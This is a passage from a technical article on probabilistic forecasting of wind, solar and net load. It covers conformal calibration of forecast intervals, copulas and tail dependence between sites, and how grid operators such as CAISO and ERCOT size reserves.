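| Autoregressive | 90.4% | 6.55 | 1.12 |
| Regime-switching | 88.4% | 5.31 | 0.97 |

Regime-switching ranks last by coverage alone but first by CRPS. It had a better CRPS than the autoregressive method in all seven months, which would happen by luck one time in 128 if the two were equally good. The autoregressive method's good coverage at 90% was also misleading, since its 50% intervals contained 55.6% of outcomes and its PIT histogram had a hump.

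Proper scores guarantee that the true distribution scores best in the long run. But every real forecast is imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Choosing a score therefore still requires judgement. Farm A's owner should care most about the pinball loss at 20%, and a reserve planner about the loss at a level far out in the tail.

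### Conformal calibration

Many operators buy forecasts from vendors and can't retrain the models. They can still correct the intervals using the record of past misses. The usual method is conformal prediction, and a common version has three steps:

1. Take *n* past hours that played no part in fitting the forecast. For each, compute the score *s* = max(*l* − *y*, *y* − *u*). If the outcome was outside the band, *s* is the size of the miss. If it was inside, *s* is negative and gives the distance to the nearer edge.
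2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *Q*.
3. Replace the next band, *l* to *u*, with *l* − *Q* to *u* + *Q*. A positive *Q* widens the band and a negative one narrows it.

Suppose a forecaster wants 80% coverage and has nine past scores: −12, −9, −7, −4, −2, 1, 3, 6 and 11 MW. The position is 10 × 0.8, or 8, so *Q* is the eighth-smallest score, 6 MW. A band of 30 to 70 MW widens to 24 to 76 MW.

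The correction can be large. In *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction*, Moradi, Tanneau and colleagues (2025) applied it to day-ahead solar forecasts from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory for 1,149 sites in 2019. They counted only daylight hours, since solar output at night is trivial to forecast. Before correction, the 90% intervals contained 47.9% of outcomes at the average Texas site, 58.8% at sites in the Southwest Power Pool (the operator for much of the Great Plains) and 71.2% at MISO sites. Afterwards, coverage was between 89% and 91% in all three regions. Correcting the sharp but poorly calibrated Texas intervals more than doubled their average width, from 21% of a site's capacity to 48%, but the Winkler score still fell by almost half.

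Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the hours would not change the probabilities of the scores. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Under exchangeability, the next hour's score in the example is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten, which is enough to guarantee an 80% chance that it is no higher than the eighth.

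The assumption fits weather poorly. Errors differ between winter and summer, so scores from July are a poor guide to January. A weather system that causes a miss in one hour is usually still there in the next. The guarantee is also only an average over all hours, so even if it held exactly, it would not apply to windy hours alone.

Mariya (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, tested corrections to temperature forecasts on a global grid, using 2017–2018 to compute the corrections and 2019–2021 to test them. Corrections made separately for each grid cell gave nearly the right coverage on average, but misses clustered in time. A miss on one day made another at the same place more likely the next day, even after allowing for some places missing more often than others. All eight methods had this problem, including those that kept updating. An operator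 who expects one bad day in ten may therefore get several close together.

Adaptive conformal inference widens the forecast band a little after each outcome that falls outside it and narrows it by a smaller amount after each outcome that falls inside, so that coverage moves back towards its target. The method depends on prompt feedback, but the outcome of a ten-day forecast isn't known for ten days.

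The other response is to use past hours that resemble the coming one. The simplest way is to sort hours into groups and compute a separate *Q* for each, which statisticians call Mondrian calibration. Gangwar, Bains and Brahma (2026), in *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting*, group sunlight forecasts by hour of the day and wind speed forecasts by how much the predictions of the seven models in their ensemble differ. If a group has fewer than 30 past cases, they use the correction for all hours instead, because a quantile from so few cases is unreliable.

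Moradi and colleagues instead give more weight to past hours with similar weather, season and time of day. In their results, a single correction added nearly the same width at every hour, so intervals for total solar output still had too little coverage in the early morning and evening, and too much around midday. At the Southwest Power Pool's sites, weighting cut the average interval width from 36% of capacity to 31%, with coverage still close to 90%.

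### Two British wind farms

Somers gives the most detailed account of what average coverage can hide at a single site. Somers forecast the half-hourly output of two wind farms, Kelmarsh, with six turbines in the English Midlands, and Penmanshiel, with 14 in southern Scotland. The forecasts were made 30 minutes, 3 hours and 24 hours ahead and covered most of 2024 at Kelmarsh and most of 2023 at Penmanshiel. To imitate real operation, weather forecasts became available only after a six-hour delay, and the correction used a past score only once its outcome would have been known.

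The six methods were persistence; ARIMA, a classical time-series model; LightGBM, which predicts quantiles with decision trees; an ensemble of models fitted to resampled data; a power curve driven by a weather ensemble; and TabPFN, an AI model pretrained for tables of data. Somers corrected each method's 90% band with up to 1,000 of the latest scores.

The correction raised LightGBM's day-ahead coverage from 83% to 90% at Kelmarsh and from 78% to 90% at Penmanshiel. The Winkler score stayed level or improved in 30 of the 36 combinations of farm, method and horizon, and worsened by less than 0.3% in the other six. Choosing the best adaptive rule with hindsight improved the score by another 3.5% on average at 30 minutes, but made it 1% worse at 24 hours.

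At Kelmarsh, LightGBM's corrected day-ahead band and persistence's band both covered about 90% of outcomes, so coverage did little to show which method was useful. LightGBM's band had an average width of 41% of the farm's capacity, while persistence's averaged 111%, which is wider than the range from no output to full output.

It also hid large differences between calm and windy hours. The table shows day-ahead coverage at Kelmarsh, with hours grouped by *forecast* wind speed.

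| Method | All hours, one correction | Below 5 m/s, one correction | 11 m/s or more, one correction | 11 m/s or more, separate correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 90% | 94% | 75% | 87% |
| ARIMA | 90% | 96% | 53% | 88% |
| Resampled ensemble | 90% | 99% | 87% | 89% |
| LightGBM | 90% | 94% | 89% | 88% |
| TabPFN | 90% | 92% | 89% | 88% |
| Weather-ensemble power curve | 91% | 91% | 93% | 90% |

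The clearest case is ARIMA, whose bands were too wide in light winds and far too narrow in strong ones. Average coverage was still exactly 90%, because light winds are much more common. Correcting the bands separately for low, medium and high forecast wind barely changed overall coverage, from 90% to 91%, but improved the Winkler score from 1.06 to 0.91. The Winkler score, which is a proper score, reflected a fault that did not show up in average coverage, although the score alone would not have shown that the fault was in high winds.

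In high winds, separate corrections cut the average energy outside the bands by over 40%, from 0.23 to 0.13 MWh per half-hour at Kelmarsh and from 0.50 to 0.29 MWh at Penmanshiel. They also made the bands 2–4% narrower on average. These figures pool all six methods, and much of the gain probably came from the weaker ones, since LightGBM and TabPFN needed little correction at Kelmarsh.

In the hours when the weather model forecast average wind and the wind turned out to be high, coverage stayed at about 55% with either kind of correction. This shows how exposed a farm is when the weather forecast fails, but it doesn't prove that the bands were too narrow given what anyone knew the day before. Even a perfect 90% band misses one hour in ten, and many of those misses fall in hours when the wind is much stronger than expected. If those hours are selected afterwards, their coverage will be below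 90% even if nothing was wrong with the forecast. ARIMA's 53% at Kelmarsh is clearly a fault, because the user knew in advance that those hours were in the high-wind group.

Forecasts of extremes can be checked fairly after the event with a conditional PIT histogram. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds* (2024) uses one because a flat ordinary PIT histogram doesn't guarantee calibration in the cases of interest. For hours in which the wind exceeded a threshold *t*, the method compares the outcome *y* only with the part of the forecast distribution *F* above *t*, by computing (*F*(*y*) − *F*(*t*))/(1 − *F*(*t*)). If the forecast is calibrated, these values should also form a flat histogram. A separate check is whether the forecast gave the right probability of exceeding *t*.

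Somers's evidence comes from two onshore farms, with about a year of tests or less at each. It also leaves out turbines that had been ordered to reduce output, which happens most often in high winds. More data would help with any such check, because dividing the hours into groups leaves fewer in each. With 100 independent hours in a group, the measured coverage of a band whose true coverage is 90% can easily fall anywhere from 84% to 96%. Misses tend to come in runs, so an estimate from 100 consecutive windy hours is even less precise.

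## Dependence between sites and hours, and what it means for grid operation

Two wind farms in the same region tend to be calm on the same days. If the weather model predicted the calm, the operator has already scheduled other plants to replace both farms and needs no extra reserve for it. Reserve covers what nobody predicted, so its size depends on whether forecasts at different sites are wrong at the same time. They may not be, even when the sites' output rises and falls together.

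### Correlated output and correlated errors

Suppose two farms always have the same forecast, which is 20 MW on half of all days and 80 MW on the other half. Each farm's actual output is 10 MW above or below the forecast, depending on a separate coin toss. The forecasts contribute a variance of 30² = 900 to each farm's output, and the errors contribute 10² = 100. Because the farms share only the forecast variance, their outputs have a correlation of 900/1,000, or 0.9, even though their errors are uncorrelated.

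Suppose now that the farms are on opposite sides of a mountain range, so that one has a forecast of 80 MW whenever the other has 20 MW, and that a single coin toss decides both errors. The covariance of the outputs is −900 + 100 = −800, which gives a correlation of −0.8, while the errors have a correlation of 1. The operator would see both farms miss their forecasts in the same direction every day, although the output records alone would suggest that the farms balance each other.

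Which correlation to use depends on what the decision-maker knows at the time. A planner studying capacity shortfalls years ahead has no weather forecast and needs the correlation of output, whereas an operator setting tomorrow's reserve has a forecast and needs the correlation of its errors.

### What makes forecasts wrong together

A weather front that arrives two hours late makes the forecast wrong at every wind farm in its path. Farms side by side along the front have forecast errors in the same hours. But if the front travels at 40 km/h, a farm 80 km further along its path has its errors two hours later, just as the first farm's forecast becomes accurate again. Comparing the two farms hour by hour could show little correlation, even though the same delay caused both errors. A storm that passes further north than expected can give northern farms more wind than forecast and southern farms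 less, so their errors have opposite signs.

Cloud links solar forecast errors to load forecast errors. Unforecast cloud cuts the output of solar plants and, at the same time, raises measured load because rooftop panels also produce less. On a hot day, it also reduces the need for air conditioning, which offsets part of this increase in load.

If a cold, still spell is more severe than forecast, heating demand is higher than expected and wind output may be lower, and both errors raise net load. Before the expensive evening of 8 January 2025 in Britain, NESO had to cut its wind forecast and raise its demand forecast. Cold can also disable power stations, as ice did in Texas in 2021. Some shared errors don't come from the weather, because a bias in one weather model affects every site whose forecast uses that model.

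### How far and how long errors stay correlated

Error correlation generally falls with distance, because a single cloud affects one plant while a pressure system forecast in the wrong place affects sites across hundreds of kilometres. Correlation tends to extend further at longer lead times, because the position of a front is uncertain a day ahead, whereas an hour ahead forecasters can see where it is and most of the remaining error is local. How quickly correlation falls with distance depends on terrain, season and the forecasting system, so an estimate from one grid can't safely be used on another.

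In *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty* (2023), the market monitor at California's grid operator, CAISO, measured how strongly net-load errors between February and September 2023 correlated with earlier errors. The correlation was 0.78 for errors 15 minutes apart, 0.4 for errors an hour apart and 0.08 for errors three hours apart.

These errors are the differences between the forecasts used in CAISO's 15-minute market and the later ones used for five-minute dispatch. The operator keeps revising such forecasts, which removes persistent mistakes. A day-ahead forecast stays fixed, so a late front can leave it wrong for many hours in a row. The figures also describe the combined net load of a group of western grid areas, so a single wind farm could behave differently.

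The correlation between hours also changes with the weather. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Data-driven Dynamic Temporal Correlation Modeling Framework for Renewable Energy Scenario Generation* that output in neighbouring hours is more strongly correlated in stable weather than in changeable weather. They let the whole correlation matrix vary with the weather forecast. Correlations averaged over the year would understate the swings in output on a stormy day, when the operator most needs to know about them.

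### Separating dependence from the marginal forecasts

In the earlier example, two sets of scenarios had identical marginal forecasts for farms A and B. The farms' outputs rose and fell together in one set and moved in opposite directions in the other. The two sets differ only in their copula, which describes how the outputs depend on each other.

The copula is the joint distribution of the farms' outputs after each output is replaced by its position in that farm's own distribution. An output at the 20% quantile becomes 0.2 and an output at the median becomes 0.5, whatever the number of megawatts. This is the same transform as in a PIT histogram. Each farm's positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their distribution doesn't depend on how much the farm produces.

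Sklar's theorem guarantees that this separation always works. For two sites with marginal distributions *F*ₐ and *F*ᵦ, it states that the joint distribution can be written as

P(*A* ≤ *a* and *B* ≤ *b*) = *C*(*F*ₐ(*a*), *F*ᵦ(*b*)),

where *C* is the copula. It also works in the other direction, since any copula combined with any marginal distributions gives a valid joint distribution. If the marginals are continuous, only one copula fits.

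For example, *C*(0.25, 0.25) is the probability that the outputs of both farms are in the lowest quarter of their own distributions. It is 0.25 if the outputs always rise and fall together, 0.0625 if they are independent, and 0 if one always rises as the other falls. The marginal forecasts are the same in all three cases.

Unlike the ordinary correlation coefficient, a copula doesn't change when output passes through a strictly increasing curve. This is useful for wind because the steep part of the power curve stretches some differences in wind speed and compresses others.

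### Tail dependence

A single correlation between two sites' forecast errors can't show how often both sites produce less than forecast in the same hour. The next table compares two pairs of sites that differ only in which errors coincide. Each site produces 50 MW less than forecast in 10 hours out of 100, 50 MW more in another 10, and exactly the forecast amount in the other 80.

| Outcome | Pair 1, hours in 100 | Pair 2, hours in 100 |
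|---|---|---|
| Both sites 50 MW short | 10 | 0 |
| One site short, the other on forecast | 0 | 20 |
| Both on forecast | 70 | 70 |
| One site with a surplus, the other on forecast | 20 | 0 |
| Both sites with a 50 MW surplus | 0 | 10 |

For both pairs, the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and their total has a standard deviation of 39 MW. But covering every shortfall takes 100 MW of reserve for Pair 1 and 50 MW for Pair 2.

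Tail dependence measures how closely two sites are related at the extremes. For low output, it is the limit of *C*(*q*, *q*)/*q* as *q* approaches zero. In words, it is the probability that one site is having one of its very worst hours when the other is.

Results differ greatly between families of copula. The most common, the Gaussian copula, takes its dependence from a multivariate normal distribution, while Student's *t* copula takes it from a distribution with heavier tails. The table uses a correlation of 0.5 for both, and four degrees of freedom for the *t* copula (fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails).

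| "Worst" hours at each site | Chance that site B is in its worst hours when site A is: independent | Gaussian copula | *t* copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% |
| Worst 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

Under the Gaussian copula, the chance keeps falling towards zero for any correlation below 1, whereas under this *t* copula it levels off at about 25%. Dong and colleagues use a Gaussian copula, so for any given weather forecast their model has no tail dependence, even if it captures the correlations well.

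Records of past errors can't easily show which family is right, because a year has fewer than nine hours in the worst 0.1%, and one or two storms may account for all of them.

### Totals and differences

The simplest effect of dependence is on the total error. Suppose 100 sites each have an error with a standard deviation of 10 MW, and every pair has a correlation ρ. The variance of the total is

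100 × 10² + 100 × 99 × ρ × 10².

If 100 sites each have a forecast error with a standard deviation of 10 MW, the spread of the total error depends on the correlation ρ between each pair of sites. If the errors are independent, the total has a variance of 10,000 MW² and a standard deviation of 100 MW. If ρ is 0.2, the variance is 208,000 MW² and the standard deviation is about 456 MW. A correlation of 0.2 would look weak on a plot of two sites, but the total variance includes the covariances of all 4,950 pairs.

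Suppose the total error follows a normal distribution and the operator will accept a shortfall in at most 2.5% of hours. If the errors are independent, 196 MW of reserve is enough. If the correlation is instead 0.2, the operator needs 894 MW, and holding only 196 MW would leave it short in about a third of hours.

Assuming independence understates the uncertainty more as sites are added, because shared errors don't average out. With 1,000 sites, the standard deviation is 316 MW under independence and about 4,480 MW at a correlation of 0.2.

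Positive correlation between two zones' forecast errors makes their total net load more uncertain, but it can make the flow on a power line between them less uncertain. If both zones need 100 MW more than forecast and each has local plants to supply it, the flow needn't change. Suppose the flow depends on the difference between the zones' net loads, and each zone's error has a standard deviation of 100 MW. If the correlation between the errors is ρ, the variance of the total error is 20,000(1 + ρ) MW², and the variance of the error in the difference is 20,000(1 − ρ) MW².

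| Correlation of errors | Standard deviation of total (MW) | Standard deviation of difference (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 110 | 167 |
| 0 | 141 | 141 |
| 0.4 | 167 | 110 |
| 0.8 | 190 | 63 |

An operator who assumes independence when the correlation is 0.8 holds too little reserve for the total and leaves too much spare capacity on the line. If the forecast puts a storm in the wrong place and the correlation becomes negative, the same operator holds too much reserve and leaves too little capacity. No simplifying assumption about the correlation is safe for both, because one that is cautious for the total is optimistic for the line.

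Load, wind and solar combine in a similar way, and their separate uncertainties don't determine the uncertainty of net load. ERCOT's *Forecast Variability Report* (2026) rates the potential error in two-day-ahead forecasts of all three and of net load. For the peak hours of 2 July, it rated load low, wind medium, solar medium and net load high. For 23 July, the first three ratings were the same, but net load was only medium. The ratings cover wide bands ("medium" for wind is anything from 1,500 to 3,000 MW), so different values within the bands could explain the change even if dependence stayed the same. Either way, the three separate ratings weren't enough to work out the rating for net load.

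### Ramps and batteries

The same arithmetic applies to hours. A ramp is the difference between net load in two hours, and the energy a battery must supply is a sum over several hours. In the table's example, net load in each of four evening hours is equally likely to be 100 MW above or 100 MW below the forecast, so the hourly bands are the same in both columns.

| | Errors persist | Errors alternate |
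|---|---|---|
| Possible errors over four hours (MW) | All +100, or all −100 | +100, −100, +100, −100, or the reverse |
| Unexpected change from each hour to the next | 0 MW | 200 MW |
| Energy a battery needs to cover the shortfalls | 400 MWh | 100 MWh |

(The last row ignores losses and assumes that the battery recharges during surpluses.)

Forecast errors that keep the same sign from hour to hour require a battery that lasts longer, while errors that alternate in sign require plants that can change output quickly. The same needs arise to a lesser degree when errors only partly persist or alternate. Suppose each hour's error has a standard deviation of 100 MW. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is 141 MW for the error in an hourly ramp and 200 MWh for the error in the four-hour total. With a correlation of 0.8 between every pair of hours, the first falls to 63 MW and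 the second rises to 369 MWh.

With the correlations measured in California, errors in 15-minute ramps would be about a third smaller than errors in net load, and errors in one-hour ramps would be about 10% larger. This assumes that the size of the net load errors doesn't change over the period.

Texas has an unresolved dispute about how long batteries must be able to sustain their output to count toward reserve. When ERCOT calculates how much reserve to buy, it gives credit for spare capacity that is usually available anyway, but counts only the output that can be sustained for four hours. A 100 MW battery holding 100 MWh therefore counts as 25 MW. The state's independent market monitor wants a one-hour rule, under which the same battery would count as 100 MW. In comments attached to Mago (2025), *Recommendation regarding 2026 ERCOT Methodologies for Determining Minimum Ancillary Service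 Requirement*, the monitor estimates that the four-hour rule adds 624 MW of reserve.

The monitor argues that high prices should bring more power stations online within an hour. ERCOT replies that some plants take longer to start and that other units may fail in the meantime. How long forecast errors persist matters to both arguments. But Mago (2026), in *Preview of ERCOT Recommendation regarding 2027 ERCOT Methodologies*, told ERCOT's board that ERCOT's probabilistic model did not yet fully account for needs in MWh, so ERCOT could not fully evaluate a change to the duration rules.

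### How operators combine the uncertainties

Colpani (2026) reviewed how operators in Europe, Australia and North America size reserves and found methods ranging from fixed rules to probabilistic calculations repeated for each scheduling interval.

The easiest way to account for dependence between load, wind and solar is to work with net load, which is load minus wind and solar generation. The operator records the errors in past net-load forecasts and takes a percentile of them. If wind and load errors tended to coincide in the past, the net-load errors already include the effect, so the operator does not need to model the dependence separately.

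Until February 2023, CAISO used past forecast errors to set requirements for its flexible ramping product, which reserves capacity for net-load changes minutes ahead. For each weekday hour, it used the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the errors from the same hour of the previous 40 weekdays. This "histogram" method gives almost the same requirement on a clear day as on a partly cloudy one. In a simulation with 2019 data, CAISO's *Quantile Regression Approach* (2020) showed that solar errors were largest when the forecast was in the middle of its range and smaller when it was near zero or full output.

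Fitting separate curves to load, wind and solar captures this pattern, but the three results still have to be combined. Motley calls this the "convolution challenge" in *Capturing Net Load Uncertainty*. The pattern is clear for solar alone but nearly disappears for net load, and load, wind and solar interact in complicated ways.

CAISO's answer is called mosaic quantile regression. For an upward requirement, it works as follows:

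1. For each component, fit a curve that predicts an extreme quantile of the error from the forecast and its square. Load uses a high quantile, and wind and solar use low ones, because all three raise net load.
2. Combine today's three values as if all three components went wrong together.
3. Correct this figure by the gap, over the past 180 days, between the histogram requirement for net load and the same simple combination of the histogram requirements for the components.
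4. Fit a final curve that predicts the extreme quantile of the net-load error from the corrected figure, and apply it to today's value.

Suppose the histogram requirements are 300 MW for load, 400 MW for wind and 1,200 MW for solar, which add up to 1,900 MW. If the errors are independent and normal, the requirement for net load is √(300² + 400² + 1,200²) = 1,300 MW, so the correction is −600 MW. On a clear day the solar requirement falls to 600 MW and the sum to 1,300 MW, so the same correction gives 700 MW. Under independence, the requirement should be √(300² + 400² + 600²), or about 781 MW. The final curve can reduce this gap if it recurs in past data. But the method estimates dependence only from averages over past days, so it cannot directly detect a day when load and wind errors are unusually likely to coincide.

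CAISO's market monitor found little practical benefit from the mosaic method. From February to September 2023, the method cut the average upward requirement in the 15-minute market from 1,510 MW to 1,367 MW, but coverage fell from 97% to 96%. Only 35% of the fitted coefficients in the monitor's copy of the 15-minute model were statistically different from zero. For a weekday hour, the curve at the extreme quantile depended mainly on about 13 observations. Before CAISO applied its limits, the fitted requirements ranged from −870,000 MW to 400,000 MW.

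The monitor recommended going back to the histogram while CAISO looked for something better. The monitor's tests show that the size of today's load, wind and solar forecasts adds little once the hour of day is known. A measure of how uncertain today's weather is might add more, and CAISO suggested in 2020 that the method could later use weather ensembles.

CAISO kept the mosaic method for a new product called imbalance reserve, which covers errors between the day-ahead market and real time. *Imbalance Reserve Requirements Data on OASIS* (CAISO, 2025) describes the same two stages, first the components and then net load. The requirements are again the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of net-load error, according to a webinar answer published by ESIG (2024).

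#### Adding power station failures

Operators also have to decide how to combine forecast errors with power station failures. According to draft text by ERCOT (2025), its previous rule for 30-minute reserve started with a percentile of net-load errors, between the 75th and the 95th for most hours. It then subtracted the average amount of regulation and added the 75th percentile of recent power station failures. Percentiles can't simply be added, so the rule didn't specify the overall risk.

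To assess future needs, Elia's *Adequacy and Flexibility study for Belgium (2020-2030)* combined net-load errors with plant failures by convolution, which gives the distribution of a sum when its parts are independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption if a gas plant's breakdown is unrelated to errors in the wind forecast, but much less so in an ice storm that stops both gas plants and wind turbines. For daily operation, Elia uses machine learning to estimate the risk of an imbalance from past system conditions. The algorithms listed by Elia (2023) include k-means, which groups similar past cases.

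In *Restructuring Lack of Reserve*, Australia's operator, AEMO, set the trigger for declaring a shortage of reserve at the largest credible loss of supply or a "forecast uncertainty measure" based on past errors, whichever is larger. In 2024, AEMO replaced the network of conditional probabilities that had produced the measure with a quantile regression, according to its *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024).

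To compare the three rules, suppose forecast errors alone require 600 MW of reserve and plant failures alone require 800 MW, at the same level of risk. Adding them gives 1,400 MW, and taking the larger gives 800 MW. Convolution gives 1,000 MW if the errors and failures are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. Real plant failures aren't normally distributed, so the figures are only illustrative.

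A measure based on past errors can also fail in extreme cases. On one day of tight supply in Australia, demand was up to 750 MW higher than forecast, well beyond the 99th percentile of the region's past errors, and spare generation fell to 425 MW, according to the University of Queensland's *New study highlights reserve uncertainties during peak demand events in the NEM*. Errors beyond the 99th percentile should occur in about 88 hours a year, so one such error doesn't show that the percentile was wrong, but this one came at a demand peak, when there was little spare generation to cover it.

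#### ERCOT's simulation

For 2026, ERCOT replaced its percentiles with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random combinations of events. The simulation uses four years of records, including net-load errors six hours ahead and the plant failures that accumulated over six hours. It credits 60% of the historical spare capacity at night and 25% by day. ERCOT then adjusts the requirement for each hour of the day in each month until reserves have only a one-in-ten chance per year of falling below a threshold. The threshold is the higher of 3,000 MW, at which ERCOT declares a "Watch", and the combined reserves for four-second corrections and for the sudden loss of a generating unit. ERCOT wants to be able to restore those combined reserves after using them, and according to Mago (2025), this need sets the requirement in about 99% of hours.

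The hourly failure rate that a yearly limit allows depends on how errors cluster in time. If hours were independent, a 10% chance of failure per year would allow failure in about one hour in 83,000. If failures came in runs of ten hours, it would allow about one in 8,300. Four years of data contain only about 35,000 hours, with about 120 values for a given hour of the day in a given month. The simulation reaches rarer events by combining errors, failures and spare capacity in ways that may never have occurred together, so its result depends heavily on how it combines them.

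In July 2026, ERCOT's *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026) disclosed that the model had been wrong all year because ERCOT had processed and aligned the forecast-error inputs incorrectly and because there were problems in the optimisation. Together, these errors made net load look less uncertain than it was, and the correct requirement was about 3,700 MW higher in an average hour. Misalignment is particularly dangerous in a joint calculation because each series can look right by itself while its link to the others is lost. ERCOT did not report how much of the 3,700 MW came from misalignment.

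Writing as the market monitor, McDonald and Reimers (2026) pointed out in *IMM Commentary on the 2027 AS Methodology* that Texas had no Watch all year and that reserves never fell below 4,000 MW, despite a severe winter storm and a summer peak about 6,000 MW above the previous record. They concluded that the model materially overstates risk.

That is good evidence against the model as a whole but weaker evidence against its estimates of forecast error. ERCOT had more spare capacity than it expected, partly from new batteries, and it bought more 30-minute reserve in the real-time market than the plan required. The model may have estimated the range of forecast errors correctly but underestimated the capacity available to cover them. McDonald and Reimers make this point when they object to ERCOT discounting spare capacity even though the simulation already includes its variation.

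ERCOT's week-ahead tool keeps more of the dependence. It draws week-long sequences of past errors and scales them to the uncertainty of the current forecast. If the load, wind and solar sequences all come from the same past week, the draw preserves how the errors moved together and how long they lasted. Khan lists choosing similar days separately for load, wind and solar as a next step. That could improve each forecast, but drawing the three from different weeks would lose the dependence between them.

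#### Sharing reserve between areas

All these methods for net load use totals for a system or region, which don't show where a shortfall will occur. Nordic operators calculate minimum reserves using imbalances in each market zone. Their calculation for 2026, published by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, uses data from 2023 and 2024 and allows for a surplus in one zone to offset a shortage in another.

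On 1 May 2026, CAISO expanded its day-ahead market to include two areas run by the utility PacifiCorp and introduced imbalance reserve. From May to July, requirements for this reserve were highest in the hours when solar output rises or falls fastest (Hildebrandt, 2026, *Department of Market Monitoring report*). CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026) credits the larger area's geographic diversity with reducing the total requirement. Staff's manual additions to the capacity plan also fell, averaging 125 MW in July compared with 835 MW a year earlier. Most of that drop occurred because the new reserve covers much of the uncertainty that staff used to cover by hand, not because of geographic diversity.

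Sharing also requires spare transmission capacity. If forecast errors in California and PacifiCorp's areas are independent, they partly cancel in the total, but only if power can flow from the area with a surplus to the one with a shortage. In July, transfer capability was about 600 MW, and during the heatwave at the end of the month, wildfires restricted transfers across parts of the West while demand was near its peak.

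## How joint forecasts are made

An operator needs full scenarios, not just a forecast of the total, to check individual lines or to plan for ramps and batteries. Broadly, forecasters make these scenarios either by using a copula to add dependence to their existing marginal forecasts, or by training one model to produce all the values together.

### The Gaussian copula

Pierre Pinson and colleagues brought the Gaussian copula to wind forecasting in 2009, to turn separate forecasts for each hour into scenarios that run through the whole period. Zhang, Zandehshahvar and colleagues (2024), in *Weather-Informed Probabilistic Forecasting and Scenario Generation in Power Systems*, apply it to many sites and hours at once:

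1. Collect past forecasts and their outcomes. For each site and hour, find the outcome's position in its forecast distribution, *u* = *F*(*y*), as for a PIT histogram.
2. Convert each position to a normal value, *v* = Φ⁻¹(*u*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. An outcome at the median becomes 0, and one at the 90% quantile becomes 1.28.
3. Calculate the correlation between the normal values for every pair of sites and hours. Call the resulting matrix *R*.
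4. For each new scenario, draw a set of normal values from a distribution with correlation matrix *R*.
5. Convert each draw back to a position, *u* = Φ(*v*), and read off that quantile of the site's current forecast.

Suppose the errors at farms A and B have a correlation of 0.6 on this normal scale. The computer draws two independent normal values, −0.84 and 0.32. It keeps the first for farm A and gives farm B 0.6 × (−0.84) + 0.8 × 0.32, or −0.25. The factor 0.8 is √(1 − 0.6²), which keeps the variance of farm B's value at 1. These values correspond to positions of 0.20 and 0.40, so the scenario combines farm A's 20% quantile with farm B's 40% quantile.

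The marginal forecasts stay unchanged, whatever their shape. Because step 1 compares each outcome with its own forecast, *R* describes the dependence between the forecast errors, which an operator needs to set tomorrow's reserve.

The procedure assumes the marginal forecasts are calibrated. If the forecasts for two farms are both too high every winter and too low every summer, the outcomes will fall low in the forecast distributions in winter and high in summer. Step 3 then produces a correlation even if the day-to-day errors are independent, and the scenarios for the total are too wide.

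*R* is also hard to estimate because it is so large. Zhang and colleagues forecast 48 hours ahead for 6 load zones, 286 wind farms and 376 solar farms in the region that MISO operates. Each solar scenario has 376 × 48 = 18,048 values, so *R* contains correlations for about 163 million different pairs. Two years have only 17,520 hours in which a forecast could start, and forecasts that start an hour apart cover nearly the same period. With so few cases, many of the estimated correlations partly reflect chance. Some forecasters therefore assume a simple pattern, such as correlation that decays exponentially as the gap between hours grows, and estimate only the rate of decay.

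Zhang and colleagues tested the copula on one week in each of the first nine months of 2019. For every forecast, they drew 200 scenarios with the copula and 200 in which all sites and hours were independent. The table shows how much the copula lowered the penalties for their best model, a neural network called a Temporal Fusion Transformer that takes weather forecasts as inputs.

| | Energy score, regional total over 48 hours | Variogram score between hours, regional total | Variogram score between sites, 48-hour sums |
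|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 2.1% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Wind | 4.8% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Solar | 6.9% | 1.4% | 2.3% |

The copula improved on independence in every comparison, but independence is a weak baseline. For simpler linear models, the energy score for total wind and solar fell by about 20%. Adding weather forecasts to the neural network also helped a great deal, cutting its average error at individual wind farms from 27.0% of capacity to 16.1%. A copula can't make up for a weak marginal forecast, and the network's average solar error at individual plants was 70% larger than that of forecasts from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

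Zhang and colleagues also treated load, wind and solar separately, so their results don't show whether a copula captures the dependence between the three. An operator needs that dependence to forecast net load.

A fixed Gaussian copula uses the same correlations in all weather. Dong and colleagues tested weather-dependent correlations on one wind zone and one solar zone from a 2014 forecasting competition. Their model improved the variogram score by 9.7% for solar but only 0.2% for wind, compared with the best model that used a fixed Gaussian copula. The two models also had different marginal forecasts, so these improvements don't come from the correlations alone. For wind, the result is weak evidence that varying the correlations helps.

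### Borrowing dependence from ensembles and past days

A weather ensemble already contains dependence between sites. If a front arrives late in one member, it arrives late at every farm in its path. Forecasters lose this information when they correct each site separately, because the correction produces quantiles for each site but no record of which quantile at one site belongs with which at another.

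Ensemble copula coupling, described in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (Schefzik et al., 2013), reorders the corrected quantiles at each site to match the ranks of the original ensemble members. Suppose the corrected quantiles for a four-member ensemble are 20, 40, 60 and 80 MW at farm A and 10, 30, 50 and 70 MW at farm B. A member that originally ranked highest at both farms then gets 80 MW at A and 70 MW at B.

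| Member | Original A (MW) | Original B (MW) | Rank at A | Rank at B | Corrected A (MW) | Corrected B (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 55 | 50 | 3 | 4 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 40 | 35 | 2 | 2 | 40 | 30 |
| 4 | 70 | 45 | 4 | 3 | 80 | 50 |

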